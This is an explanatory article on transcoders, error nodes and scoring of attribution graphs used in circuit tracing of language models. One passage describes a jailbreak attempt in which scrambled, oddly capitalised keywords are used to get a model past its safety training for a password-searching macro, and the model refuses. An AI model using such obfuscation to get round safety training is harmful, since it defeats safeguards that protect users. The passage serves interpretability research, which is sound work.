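# Sparsity, skip connections and error nodes in attribution graphs: choosing transcoders for circuit tracing

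## What an attribution graph shows and why it contains error nodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at its output for a single prompt, usually a single next token (a word or part of one). The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the internal concepts that became active while the model processed them, and the candidate next tokens. Each arrow, or edge, has a number for how strongly one node pushed a later node up or down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained neural network performs, use these graphs to find intermediate steps that never appear in the model's text. In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for building such graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) asked the small model Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, and the graph contained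 a group of nodes for Texas, which the prompt does not mention.

The concept nodes come from transcoders, separate networks that researchers train to imitate parts of the model. The imitation is never perfect, so the graph also includes error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders miss and which nobody can interpret.

### The parts of the model that need explaining

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes every position separately through a nonlinear function. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it:

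x ← x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x)

At any depth, the vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. It matters for attribution because a component that reads from it receives a separate contribution from each term in the sum.

This bookkeeping breaks down at the MLP layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives two reasons why MLP neurons, the obvious units for a diagram, are hard to read. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so it is hard to tell when the neuron is active, and a neuron is often "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the concepts get overlapping directions and each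 neuron responds to several of them. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real model is due to superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that polysemantic neurons also occur in models with spare capacity.

### Transcoders

A transcoder stands in for an MLP layer and is trained to predict the layer's output from the same input. It uses many more units than the layer does, but only a few are active at a time. These units are called features, and ideally each represents a single recognisable concept.

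The prediction takes three steps. An encoder holds one direction per feature and measures how far the input points along each. An activation function then sets most of these measurements to exactly zero, for instance by cutting off everything below a threshold or by keeping only the largest few. Finally a decoder, which holds a second direction per feature, scales each of its directions by the feature's activation and adds them up. In symbols:

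z = f(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, E the encoder matrix, f the activation function, z the list of feature activations, D the decoder matrix and ŷ the predicted output. Some designs leave out the constant offsets b and c. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Their transcoders have 32,768 features at each layer, of which only about 10 are active on any one token.

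To train a transcoder, researchers leave the language model itself untouched, run it over a large body of text, and record what goes into and comes out of the MLP layer. They then adjust E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true output y and the prediction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ means fewer active features and a worse fit. Other penalties can also produce sparsity, and an activation function that fixes the number of active features makes a penalty unnecessary.

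Earlier work had proposed transcoders without exploring them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) was the first rigorous evaluation. It compared them with sparse autoencoders, an older tool that reconstructs a vector from itself instead of predicting an output from an input. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders balanced sparsity against fidelity at least as well. In a blind reading, raters found 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The fidelity result has not held everywhere. Shi and colleagues cite a later release of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B in which transcoders did worse than autoencoders at all six layers tested. But the reason to prefer transcoders for tracing is that they simplify the links between features. A link between two autoencoder features on either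 side of an MLP layer runs through that layer's nonlinear function, so its strength changes with every input in a way that is hard to untangle. A transcoder removes this difficulty by replacing the nonlinear function.

People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens that its decoder direction makes more likely. They can also check which input tokens activate it most directly. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that these were endings of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

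Features can be closer to neurons than this account suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, though the neuron is harder to interpret when weaker activations are included. Across 13 openly available transcoders, features that closely match a single neuron made up roughly half of the active features in late layers. Transcoders are clearly better on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated them most. The feature fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron did so in almost none.

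Transcoders come in two main kinds. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each feature writes only to the MLP output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of near-duplicate features across layers.

### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the procedure that circuit-tracer and later studies use. The first step is to build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's prediction takes the place of every MLP layer. When the replacement model runs on its own, it only roughly matches the original, because errors at one layer distort the input to the next and accumulate. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built from the largest CLT, which had 10 million features, agreed with the original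 on the most likely next token for only about half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that were very easy for the original model.

The next step is to freeze the remaining nonlinearities outside the MLP layers. Attention computes a pattern of weights that determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the stream itself before a component reads it. The researcher runs the original model on the prompt, records the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and then treats them as constants. As a result, the graph can show what attention moved from one position to another, but not why attention went there. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The graph has arrows from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally",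 but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model matched the second "Aunt" to the first.

At every layer and token position, the researcher then subtracts the transcoder's prediction ŷ from the true MLP output y and adds the difference back in as a fixed vector, which becomes an error node in the graph. With these vectors added, every layer's output and the final output match the original model's exactly. Ameisen and colleagues call this version the local replacement model because its frozen values and error vectors are specific to one prompt. The error vectors guarantee the match however good or bad the transcoders are, so it isn't evidence that the transcoders work the way the model does.

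What remains is to compute the edges. With everything else held constant, the input to each feature, before its activation function, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and an edge is one term of that sum. Take two PLT features at the same token position, an earlier one s and a later one t. For the route that runs straight along the residual stream, the edge from s to t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

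where aₛ is the activation of s on this prompt, dₛ its decoder direction and eₜ the encoder direction of t. In words, the edge is how active the source is, times how well the direction it writes lines up with the direction that the target reads. Only the first factor depends on the prompt; training fixes the second.

Information can also travel through attention, from one position to another. Because the attention patterns are frozen, these routes are linear too, and a matrix J can collect all of them along with the direct one:

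A(s→t) = aₛ × (dₛᵀ J eₜ)

For a CLT feature, the edge weight is the sum of these terms over all the layers it writes to before t reads. Edges from prompt tokens and error nodes use the same formula, but the token's or error's own vector replaces aₛ times dₛ. For edges into a candidate next token, the direction that raises that token's score replaces eₜ.

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and the true MLP output is (3, 1). A single active feature, with activation 2 and decoder direction (1.25, 0.5), predicts (2.5, 1), so the error node holds the difference, (0.5, 0). A later feature with encoder direction (1, 2) then receives 2 × (1.25 + 1) = 4.5 from the first feature and 0.5 from the error node. The total is 5, exactly what the true output would have contributed. A reader can trace the 4.5 further back by asking what activated the first feature, but can't trace the 0.5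 past the error node.

### Why error nodes have no inputs

An edge into a node requires an input direction for that node. A feature has its encoder direction, but an error node has no input direction because it is only the difference between the MLP layer's output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. In the original model, this error does depend on the layer's input, but through the part of the nonlinear function that the transcoder failed to learn, so the replacement model contains no description of the dependence. The attribution procedure therefore takes the error vector as given. Error nodes "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, with edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones.

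Zhuo and colleagues define one error node for each layer and token position, so a 20-token prompt in a 36-layer model has 720 of them. Better transcoders shrink the vectors inside the nodes but don't change how many there are. Measuring how much of the output traces back to error nodes, as the replacement and completeness scores do, is therefore more useful than counting them.

Error nodes sometimes make up nearly all of the relevant part of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for an office macro that searches for passwords, scrambling the key words and capitalising them erratically to get past its safety training. The model refused. The graph showed refusal-related features active where the reply began, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal features came from.

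Ameisen and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the prompt looked little like ordinary text and a transcoder predicts poorly on inputs unlike its training data. The failure still matters because attempts to get around safety training are often deliberately unusual and are among the cases people most want to explain. In their other published examples, the researchers identified interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes, which obstruct an explanation when they lie on the path a reader needs to trace.

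### The practitioner's problem

The simplest way to shrink the errors is to let more features be active, but each active feature adds a node to read. The graphs are already large. Ameisen and colleagues report up to millions of edges for short prompts, and often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning, which removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained, doubling the number of active features lowered the unexplained share of the MLP output's variance by only about 9% of its value, so a starting share of 27% would fall to a little under 25%. Training for fewer active features makes the graph quicker to read but leaves more of the computation in error nodes.

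A skip connection looks like a way out of this bargain. It adds a linear map S directly from the transcoder's input to its output:

ŷ = Dz + Sx + c

The map has no sparsity penalty and is always active. It can reproduce the roughly linear part of the MLP layer's behaviour, which lowers the reconstruction error without adding features for the reader to interpret. It is less certain that the graph then explains more of the model's output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added terms of this kind to a replacement model built from neurons, the reconstruction error fell but the predictions came no closer to the original model's.

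## Measuring how readable and how complete a graph is

Researchers usually report a transcoder's fit as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares its squared error with the error of always guessing the average output:

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

Here E is an average over many tokens and ȳ is the mean MLP output. An FVU of 0 means a perfect fit, and an FVU of 1 means the transcoder does no better than always predicting ȳ. FVU describes one layer at a time over a large body of text. Finding out how much of the error reaches the output on a given prompt, or whether anyone could read the resulting graph, requires measures of the graph itself.

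### Size, path length and clarity

The number of feature nodes in a graph before pruning depends largely on L0, the average number of features active on a token. The transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained have a total L0 of 360 across 36 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces about 7,200 feature nodes, plus 720 error nodes. Some papers report the total L0, while others report it per layer, which would be 10 here. A feature can receive input from any node in an earlier layer at the same or an earlier token position, so doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of possible edges.

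Two graphs of the same size can differ in how many steps a reader has to follow from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure this as the average path length from input tokens to output, with stronger paths counting for more. In a pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Part of the difference comes from chains of near-duplicate features that a CLT can merge. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter path is much quicker to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model really does build up its answer through repeated reinforcement. A low average path length is therefore not evidence that a graph is accurate.

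A small graph with short paths is still useless if nobody can tell what its nodes stand for. Reading thousands of features by hand is slow, so researchers give most of the work to language models. Typically one model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it, and a second model, the judge, tries to predict the feature's behaviour from the description. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), the first model saw 40 short passages, four from each of ten bands of activation strength, so that the description had to fit weak activations as well as strong ones. The common tests differ in what they ask of the judge:

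- In detection, the judge predicts which whole passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting marks the tokens that activate the feature.
- In simulation, the judge estimates how strongly the feature activates on each token.
- In a sort test, the judge sees example texts for two features, without any description, and decides which of the two a new text belongs to.

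*Group-SAE* (2024) uses detection and fuzzing together because a description can pick out the right passages without identifying the right words in them. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that fuzzing needs only a yes-or-no answer for each marked token, which is easier than the continuous estimates simulation requires. The sort test comes from the Anthropic interpretability team's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The final score is usually the share of correct answers or a variant of it. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the widely used benchmark SAEBench has the judge predict which held-out sequences activate a feature and averages over the answers.

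These scores are easy to compute and useful for spotting bad features, but a high score is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment on sparse autoencoders in which researchers froze or constrained part of each dictionary at its random starting values and trained the rest. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Human judgments have a similar weakness. In an older study of the language model BERT, which the same survey covers, annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated the model's own coordinates, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for random sets of sentences.

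A description can also fit the texts collected for a feature but fail on new ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features with automated scores above 0.9 that did not activate on any of the texts generated to match their descriptions, although for three of them the generated texts may have been the problem. It also found features that scored 0.6 or below but looked perfectly clear to a human reader. Nearly all of this evidence is about autoencoders, but researchers score transcoder features with the same procedures, and there is no obvious reason to trust the scores more there.

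### Tracing influence back to the prompt

A graph can be very readable because it leaves most of the computation in error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores to measure this, the replacement score and the completeness score. Both are calculated from a quantity called influence, which Zhuo and colleagues define exactly.

The calculation starts from the edge weights A(u→v). For each node v, take the absolute value of every incoming edge and divide by their total:

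Â(v,u) = |A(u→v)| / Σ |A(u′→v)|

Row v of the matrix Â now lists the share of v's input that comes from each earlier node u, and the shares add up to one. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Squaring Â adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, cubing it does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The sum over every length is the influence matrix:

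B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and B(v,u) is the influence of u on v. The series is finite because edges run only forwards through the model, so powers of Â higher than the length of the longest path are zero. The measure of path length comes from cutting the series off early. If the first two or three terms contain a larger share of the tokens' influence on the output, the paths are shorter. Influence is also a reasonable guide to importance. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, influence predicted the change in the output better than direct edges or activation strength did.

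The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output t:

Replacement = Σ B(t,e), summed over all tokens e

Every path backwards from the output ends at a node without inputs, which is either a token or an error node. The influences of all tokens and error nodes on the output therefore add up to one, and the error share is one minus the replacement score. The replacement score is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to that input's share of the direct influence on the node.

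The completeness score looks at one step at a time. Let f(v) be the share of v's input that comes from tokens and features, as opposed to error nodes. The score is the average of f(v) over every node that has inputs, weighted by how much the node matters:

Completeness = Σ w(v) f(v) / Σ w(v)

The weight w(v) is the node's influence on the output, B(t,v), and the output node itself has a weight of 1.

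Suppose an output receives 3 units from a feature F and 1 unit from an error node, while F receives 4 units from a token and 1 unit from an earlier error node. F supplies 0.75 of what the output receives, and the token supplies 0.8 of what F receives. The token reaches the output only through F, so the replacement score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The error share is the remaining 0.40, with 0.25 coming directly from the later error node and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 coming from the earlier one through F.

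For completeness, the output node has f = 0.75 and a weight of 1, and F has f = 0.8 and a weight of 0.75:

(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.75) = 1.35 / 1.75 ≈ 0.77

The weight on the output node affects the result. If the average covered only features, the answer would be 0.80.

The replacement score treats a path as unexplained if it meets an error node at any step, while completeness gives partial credit for the steps that are explained. Replacement therefore multiplies along a path, and completeness averages over it. In a chain of five steps where every node receives 90% of its input from tokens or features, completeness is 0.90 but replacement is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The best CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained had similar averages, 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement.

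The definitions also imply a simple relation between the two scores:

Completeness = 1 − (error share) / L

L is the average number of steps in the backward walk before it reaches a token or an error node. In the worked example L is 1.75, and 1 − 0.40/1.75 is again about 0.77. At the same error share, a graph with longer paths gets a higher completeness score, so completeness is a poor way to compare designs whose paths differ in length. On one prompt, a CLT and a set of PLTs from Ameisen and colleagues had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Replacement is the better measure of how much of the output traces back to the prompt. Completeness is more useful for judging, partway through a graph, how likely the next step back is to end in an error node.

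### What a high score can hide

Taking absolute values discards the signs of the edges, even though large contributions often cancel. For example, if a node receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error node, its net input is 2. Half of that comes from the error node, which gets only 1/20 of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would raise the error's share here to 1/11. Absolute values can also overstate error. If two error nodes contribute +5 and −5, they have no net effect on the target, but the scores still include 10 units of error.

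A denser dictionary could score better without fitting better, for example when its features' contributions partly cancel. If a feature contributes +3 to a node and an error contributes +1, the error's share of the total absolute contribution is 1/4. If another dictionary splits the +3 into +5 and −2, the node's input stays the same, but the error's share falls to 1/8.

There is some evidence that density affects the replacement score in practice. One of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared used JumpReLU, an activation function with a learned threshold. It had the worst FVU, at 32.17%, with 452 active features per token, but its replacement score of 0.589 was higher than the 0.577 of a CLT with an FVU of 27.64% and 360 active features. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the extra features, which offer more paths for influence. They did not test that explanation separately, and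 it can't fully account for the scores, because a third CLT scored 0.578 with only 289 active features and an FVU of 29.04%.

Both scores are meaningful only alongside a measure of readability. For example, a researcher could skip the transcoder and use every MLP neuron as a feature. The reconstruction would be exact, no influence would come from error nodes, and both scores would be 1.0. But for GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, the graph of a 20-token prompt would have about 737,000 neuron nodes, and the reader would be no closer to an explanation.

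Both scores also count steps in full even when those steps explain very little. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the arrows from the first "Sally" to the prediction count as explained because frozen attention is never counted as error.

Neither score depends on what the features mean, so shuffling all the labels in a graph would leave both unchanged. The scores also don't measure whether the original model works the way the graph describes, which only interventions on the model can test, since a transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's outputs through a different computation.

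Despite its name, the replacement score doesn't measure how well the replacement model runs on its own. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by several interpretability groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2 transcoders to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while FVU barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. The replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The most likely reason is that the score describes the error-corrected graph, while the replacement model runs without the corrections.

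### Comparing scores between papers

Published scores vary a good deal, and much of the variation is unrelated to the quality of the transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with FVU between 0.2 and 0.3. The best CLT from Zhuo and colleagues has an FVU in the same range, 0.27, but a replacement score of only 0.617. It imitates a much deeper model, so error can enter each path at more layers.

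The prompts also matter when comparing scores. Zhuo and colleagues excluded easy prompts. They kept only those where the model predicted the correct next token without being too sure of it, and where that token was rare in general text and did not appear in the prompt. *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of 0.77 for one of its example graphs, which uses the far simpler prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'.

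*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) scored unpruned graphs for 300 conversations of two, four and six turns, and both scores rose with the number of turns. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or the tokens' own share of the influence may change, but nobody has yet tested either explanation. The first token can also distort a comparison. GPT-2 produces unusually large vectors at that position, so Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token in front of every prompt and excluded it from the attribution.

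Pruning lowers the scores if researchers count everything they prune as error. Ameisen and colleagues do this, and on one prompt completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27. Lindsey and colleagues do much the same by adding each deleted feature's output to the error node at its layer and position. Without such a rule, pruning can raise the scores even though the transcoder is no better. In the worked example, deleting the earlier error node and rescaling F's remaining input to one would raise the replacement score from 0.60 to 0.75.

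Scores with the same name can also measure different things. On Neuronpedia, a website where people build and share attribution graphs, both scores can refer to a subgraph that a user has selected and grouped. According to the definitions in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only the grouped features count as explained, so a good feature that the user left out lowers the score just as an error node would. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own hand-picked subgraphs because these often omit necessary but uninteresting parts of the computation, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

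Comparing two replacement scores is therefore informative only when both come from the same model and prompts, with the same pruning and at a stated L0. Matching L0 exactly is often impractical because some training methods don't let the researcher set it directly. Lindsey and colleagues instead train each design at several sparsity levels and plot replacement score against L0. One design is better than another if its curve is higher over the range of L0 where a person could still read the graph.

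## Setting the sparsity level and deciding how much to prune

Training determines how many transcoder features are active on each token, and pruning then removes the ones that matter little to the output on a particular prompt. Together they determine how many nodes a reader has to examine. Pruning again with a different threshold takes little compute, but changing the training sparsity means retraining the transcoder.

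### How a penalty sets L0

With a sparsity penalty, researchers don't choose L0 directly. They pick the coefficient λ, train the transcoder and count the active features afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs with this penalty:

penalty = λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The sum runs over every feature in every layer, and aᵢ is the activation of feature i on the current token. An inactive feature has aᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, because tanh(0) = 0.

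The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the norm of the feature's decoder vectors, concatenated across all the layers it writes to. Multiplying it by the activation gives the size of the feature's output. If the penalty left out this factor, training could lower it without changing the predictions, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

The function tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and then levels off at 1, and the constant c controls how soon it does so. If c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ is 0.1, the penalty for the feature is about 0.1λ. At 1 it is 0.76λ, at 3 it is 0.995λ, and at 30 it is λ. The tanh penalty therefore mostly leaves strong activations alone, whereas the older penalty, which adds up the activations themselves, is ten times as large at 30 as at 3 and so pushes strong activations down even when the feature clearly belongs there.

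When active features are well above zero, the penalty is close to λ times the number of active features, so keeping a feature active on a token lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than about λ. L0 is the number of features that meet this condition, and it depends on the model, the layer, the dictionary size and the scale of the activations.

Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds over all layers because, in early experiments, that range gave results they could interpret in their graph viewer. They did not report a measured optimum. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had an L0 of 88 over all layers and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable commercial model from Anthropic, a CLT with 30 million features had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. The Haiku CLT had nearly three times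 as many active features and still almost twice the error, so an L0 that works for one model is a poor guide to what another will need.

The sparsity coefficient λ is an even worse guide. Ameisen and colleagues could use the same λ for every dictionary size in the 18-layer model, but in Haiku, L0 grew with dictionary size unless they also raised λ.

Moving λ to a different model can go badly wrong. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained per-layer transcoders for three models that generate images from text. These models process image and text in two separate streams, each with its own MLP layers. The researchers tuned λ on the first model and reused it on the other two. The results for the image stream were:

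| Model | L0 per layer | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 82–605 | 0.04–0.30 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 137–584 | 0.04–0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 867–2,986 | 0.013–0.062 |

The third model's transcoders had half as many features (24,576 per layer instead of 49,152), so between 3.5% and 12% of the dictionary was active at once. Mazur and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the activations, which were about ten times smaller in that model. They divided the error term by the variance of the MLP output but did not rescale the penalty, which was the plain sum of activations, so the same λ penalised the smaller activations less. Scaling all MLP outputs to a standard size before training, as Zhuo and colleagues do, should remove much of this problem.

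It would not remove all of it. Even within FLUX.1 schnell, L0 varied sevenfold between layers at a single value of λ. The text stream also needed a different value from the image stream, because a λ low enough for text left the image transcoders dense, and one high enough for images ruined the text stream's reconstruction.

Lindsey and colleagues note that L0 also depends on the constant inside the tanh and on the learning rate, and that a bad combination can leave many features dead. In practice, reaching a chosen L0 takes several training runs. Zhuo and colleagues tried building the target into the penalty, making it proportional to the squared distance between the current L0 and a target of 360 over all layers. This penalty shrinks as L0 approaches the target, so the reconstruction term outweighed it and L0 stalled at 452. The difficulty of reaching a target L0 is one of the main arguments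 for activation functions that fix the number of active features directly.

### What extra active features buy

Fixing the number directly also makes it possible to measure the price of sparsity, because L0 can change while everything else stays the same. Zhuo and colleagues trained a series of CLTs with k active features per layer, for k between 5 and 20, and found that the error followed a power law:

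FVU ∝ k^−0.13

Doubling k multiplies the error by 2^−0.13, or about 0.91, which is the 9% reduction mentioned earlier. Raising the total number of active features across all 36 layers from 180 to 720, the full tested range, removes only about 16% of the error.

By the same formula, halving the error would require multiplying k by 2^(1/0.13), or roughly 200. Starting from 10 features per layer, that is about 2,000 per layer and over 70,000 per token, or around 1.5 million feature nodes for a 20-token prompt. This extrapolates far outside the fitted range, and the true curve could bend well before then. Even so, the estimate shows that raising L0 is not a realistic way to get rid of error nodes.

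A larger dictionary lowers the error without adding nodes to the graph, though it needs more memory and training compute. Zhuo and colleagues also varied the number of features per layer, m, from 8,192 to 32,768 while keeping k at 10, and found FVU ∝ m^−0.16. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowers the error by about 11%, slightly more than doubling k does. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 18-layer model, where larger dictionaries had lower error at roughly the same L0. It makes sense to train the largest dictionary that memory and compute allow before letting more features be active. By the same arithmetic, though, halving the error would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

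Reconstruction error is only a proxy for how much of the output traces back to the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues measured this more directly by plotting replacement score against L0. For GPT-2, they trained each transcoder on 100 million tokens and averaged the score over unpruned graphs for 260 prompts. As expected, sparser transcoders had lower replacement scores. The relationships between error, L0 and replacement score were similar for Llama 3.2 1B, a more recent model.

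CLTs generally did better than PLTs, though not dramatically, in the range the researchers cared about, which was up to a few hundred active features per token across all layers. Within any one design, transcoders with lower reconstruction error had higher replacement scores. FVU is therefore a reasonable substitute for the replacement score when tuning the L0 of a single design, and it takes much less compute than generating hundreds of graphs. It can't be used to choose between designs, because its relationship to the replacement score differs between them, most visibly when a transcoder has a skip connection.

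Part of the rise in replacement score along these curves may not reflect a better fit, because extra features may raise the score simply by giving influence more paths to follow. The fall in FVU doesn't have this bias, so it is the stronger evidence that denser transcoders capture more.

### Whether sparser features are clearer

Pruning can also make graphs smaller, so the case for training with a low L0 depends largely on whether sparsity makes individual features easier to understand. It clearly does when sparse models are compared with dense ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. In their main model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active on a token. In a detection test on 100 random neurons, the judge was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an equally wide model with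 no limit on active neurons and 50% for random guessing.

Between one sparse transcoder and another, the gain is much smaller. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* includes a direct comparison on a layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model, with 32 or 64 features active in the layer:

| Active features per layer | Fuzzing | Detection | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
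| 32 | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| 64 | 83.7% | 77.5% | 1.46% |

The sparser transcoder scored higher on both tests, but only by 1.7 and 1.2 percentage points, and the small difference reversed when a skip connection was added. The last column gives the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the transcoder replaces the MLP layer. This increase should be smaller for the denser transcoder, but it was larger. For the autoencoders in the same experiment, it fell as expected, from 1.10% for the sparser one to 0.79% for the denser one. With one training run at each setting, an unlucky run may explain the transcoder result, in which case the interpretability scores may be unreliable too. At most, the comparison supports a slight preference for sparser features in this range.

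Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give a stronger reason not to push L0 as low as possible. In *Sparse but Wrong*, they argue that when L0 is below the number of concepts present, the dictionary begins to blend concepts that tend to occur together, which makes features less clear.

A small example shows why blending reduces error. Suppose concepts A and B add orthogonal unit vectors to the MLP output, and B is present on half of the tokens where A is. Only one feature may be active per token, and on these tokens it is the feature for A. If that feature writes only A's vector, (1, 0), the squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.5. If it writes (1, 0.5), the squared error is 0.25 in both cases. The blended feature has half the average error, so training will produce it instead of the correct one.

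In an attribution graph, the blended feature produces a false edge. On a token where A occurs without B, the true output is (1, 0) and the prediction is (1, 0.5), so the error node contains (0, −0.5). A later feature that reads B then receives +0.5 from the feature labelled A and −0.5 from the error node. These contributions cancel, but the graph still shows an edge from A to a feature about B on a prompt unrelated to B.

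Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic data for which they had defined the true concepts. One dataset had 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, and they trained sparse autoencoders on it with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the autoencoder recovered the concepts exactly. At 18, some features were blends but many were still correct. At 5, every feature was affected, including those for the most common concepts.

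With only 5 features active, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary that the researchers built by hand from the correct concepts had an error of 4.88. Dictionaries are usually compared by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, and the correct one would lose that comparison. The researchers also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. In a smaller test, they started an autoencoder at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the true 2, and it drifted into blended features.

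Negative correlations cause the same problem with the opposite sign. If two concepts rarely occur together, the feature for one picks up a negative amount of the other. This is true of most pairs of specific concepts in a language, so a feature could end up with small negative amounts of a great many unrelated concepts.

All of these experiments use autoencoders, but the same incentive should exist for transcoders, because the argument needs only a squared error and a limit on the number of active features, and transcoders have both. The size of the effect in a real transcoder is harder to guess. The closest evidence comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who know the true answer because the MLP layer in their model is already sparse. Each neuron in that layer adds a fixed vector to the output, and they measured how closely a transcoder's decoder directions matched those vectors. With 8 active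 features, the same number as in the real layer, the average cosine similarity between each true vector and its best match was 0.709 (1 would be a perfect match). With 4 active features, it fell to 0.661.

This fits the prediction that too low an L0 damages the features, but the drop is modest. Some of it may have another cause, since a transcoder with 8 active features has exactly the same form as the layer it imitates and one with 4 does not. The match was also far from perfect at the correct sparsity. Transcoders with 16 active features still recovered the true vectors better than autoencoders did.

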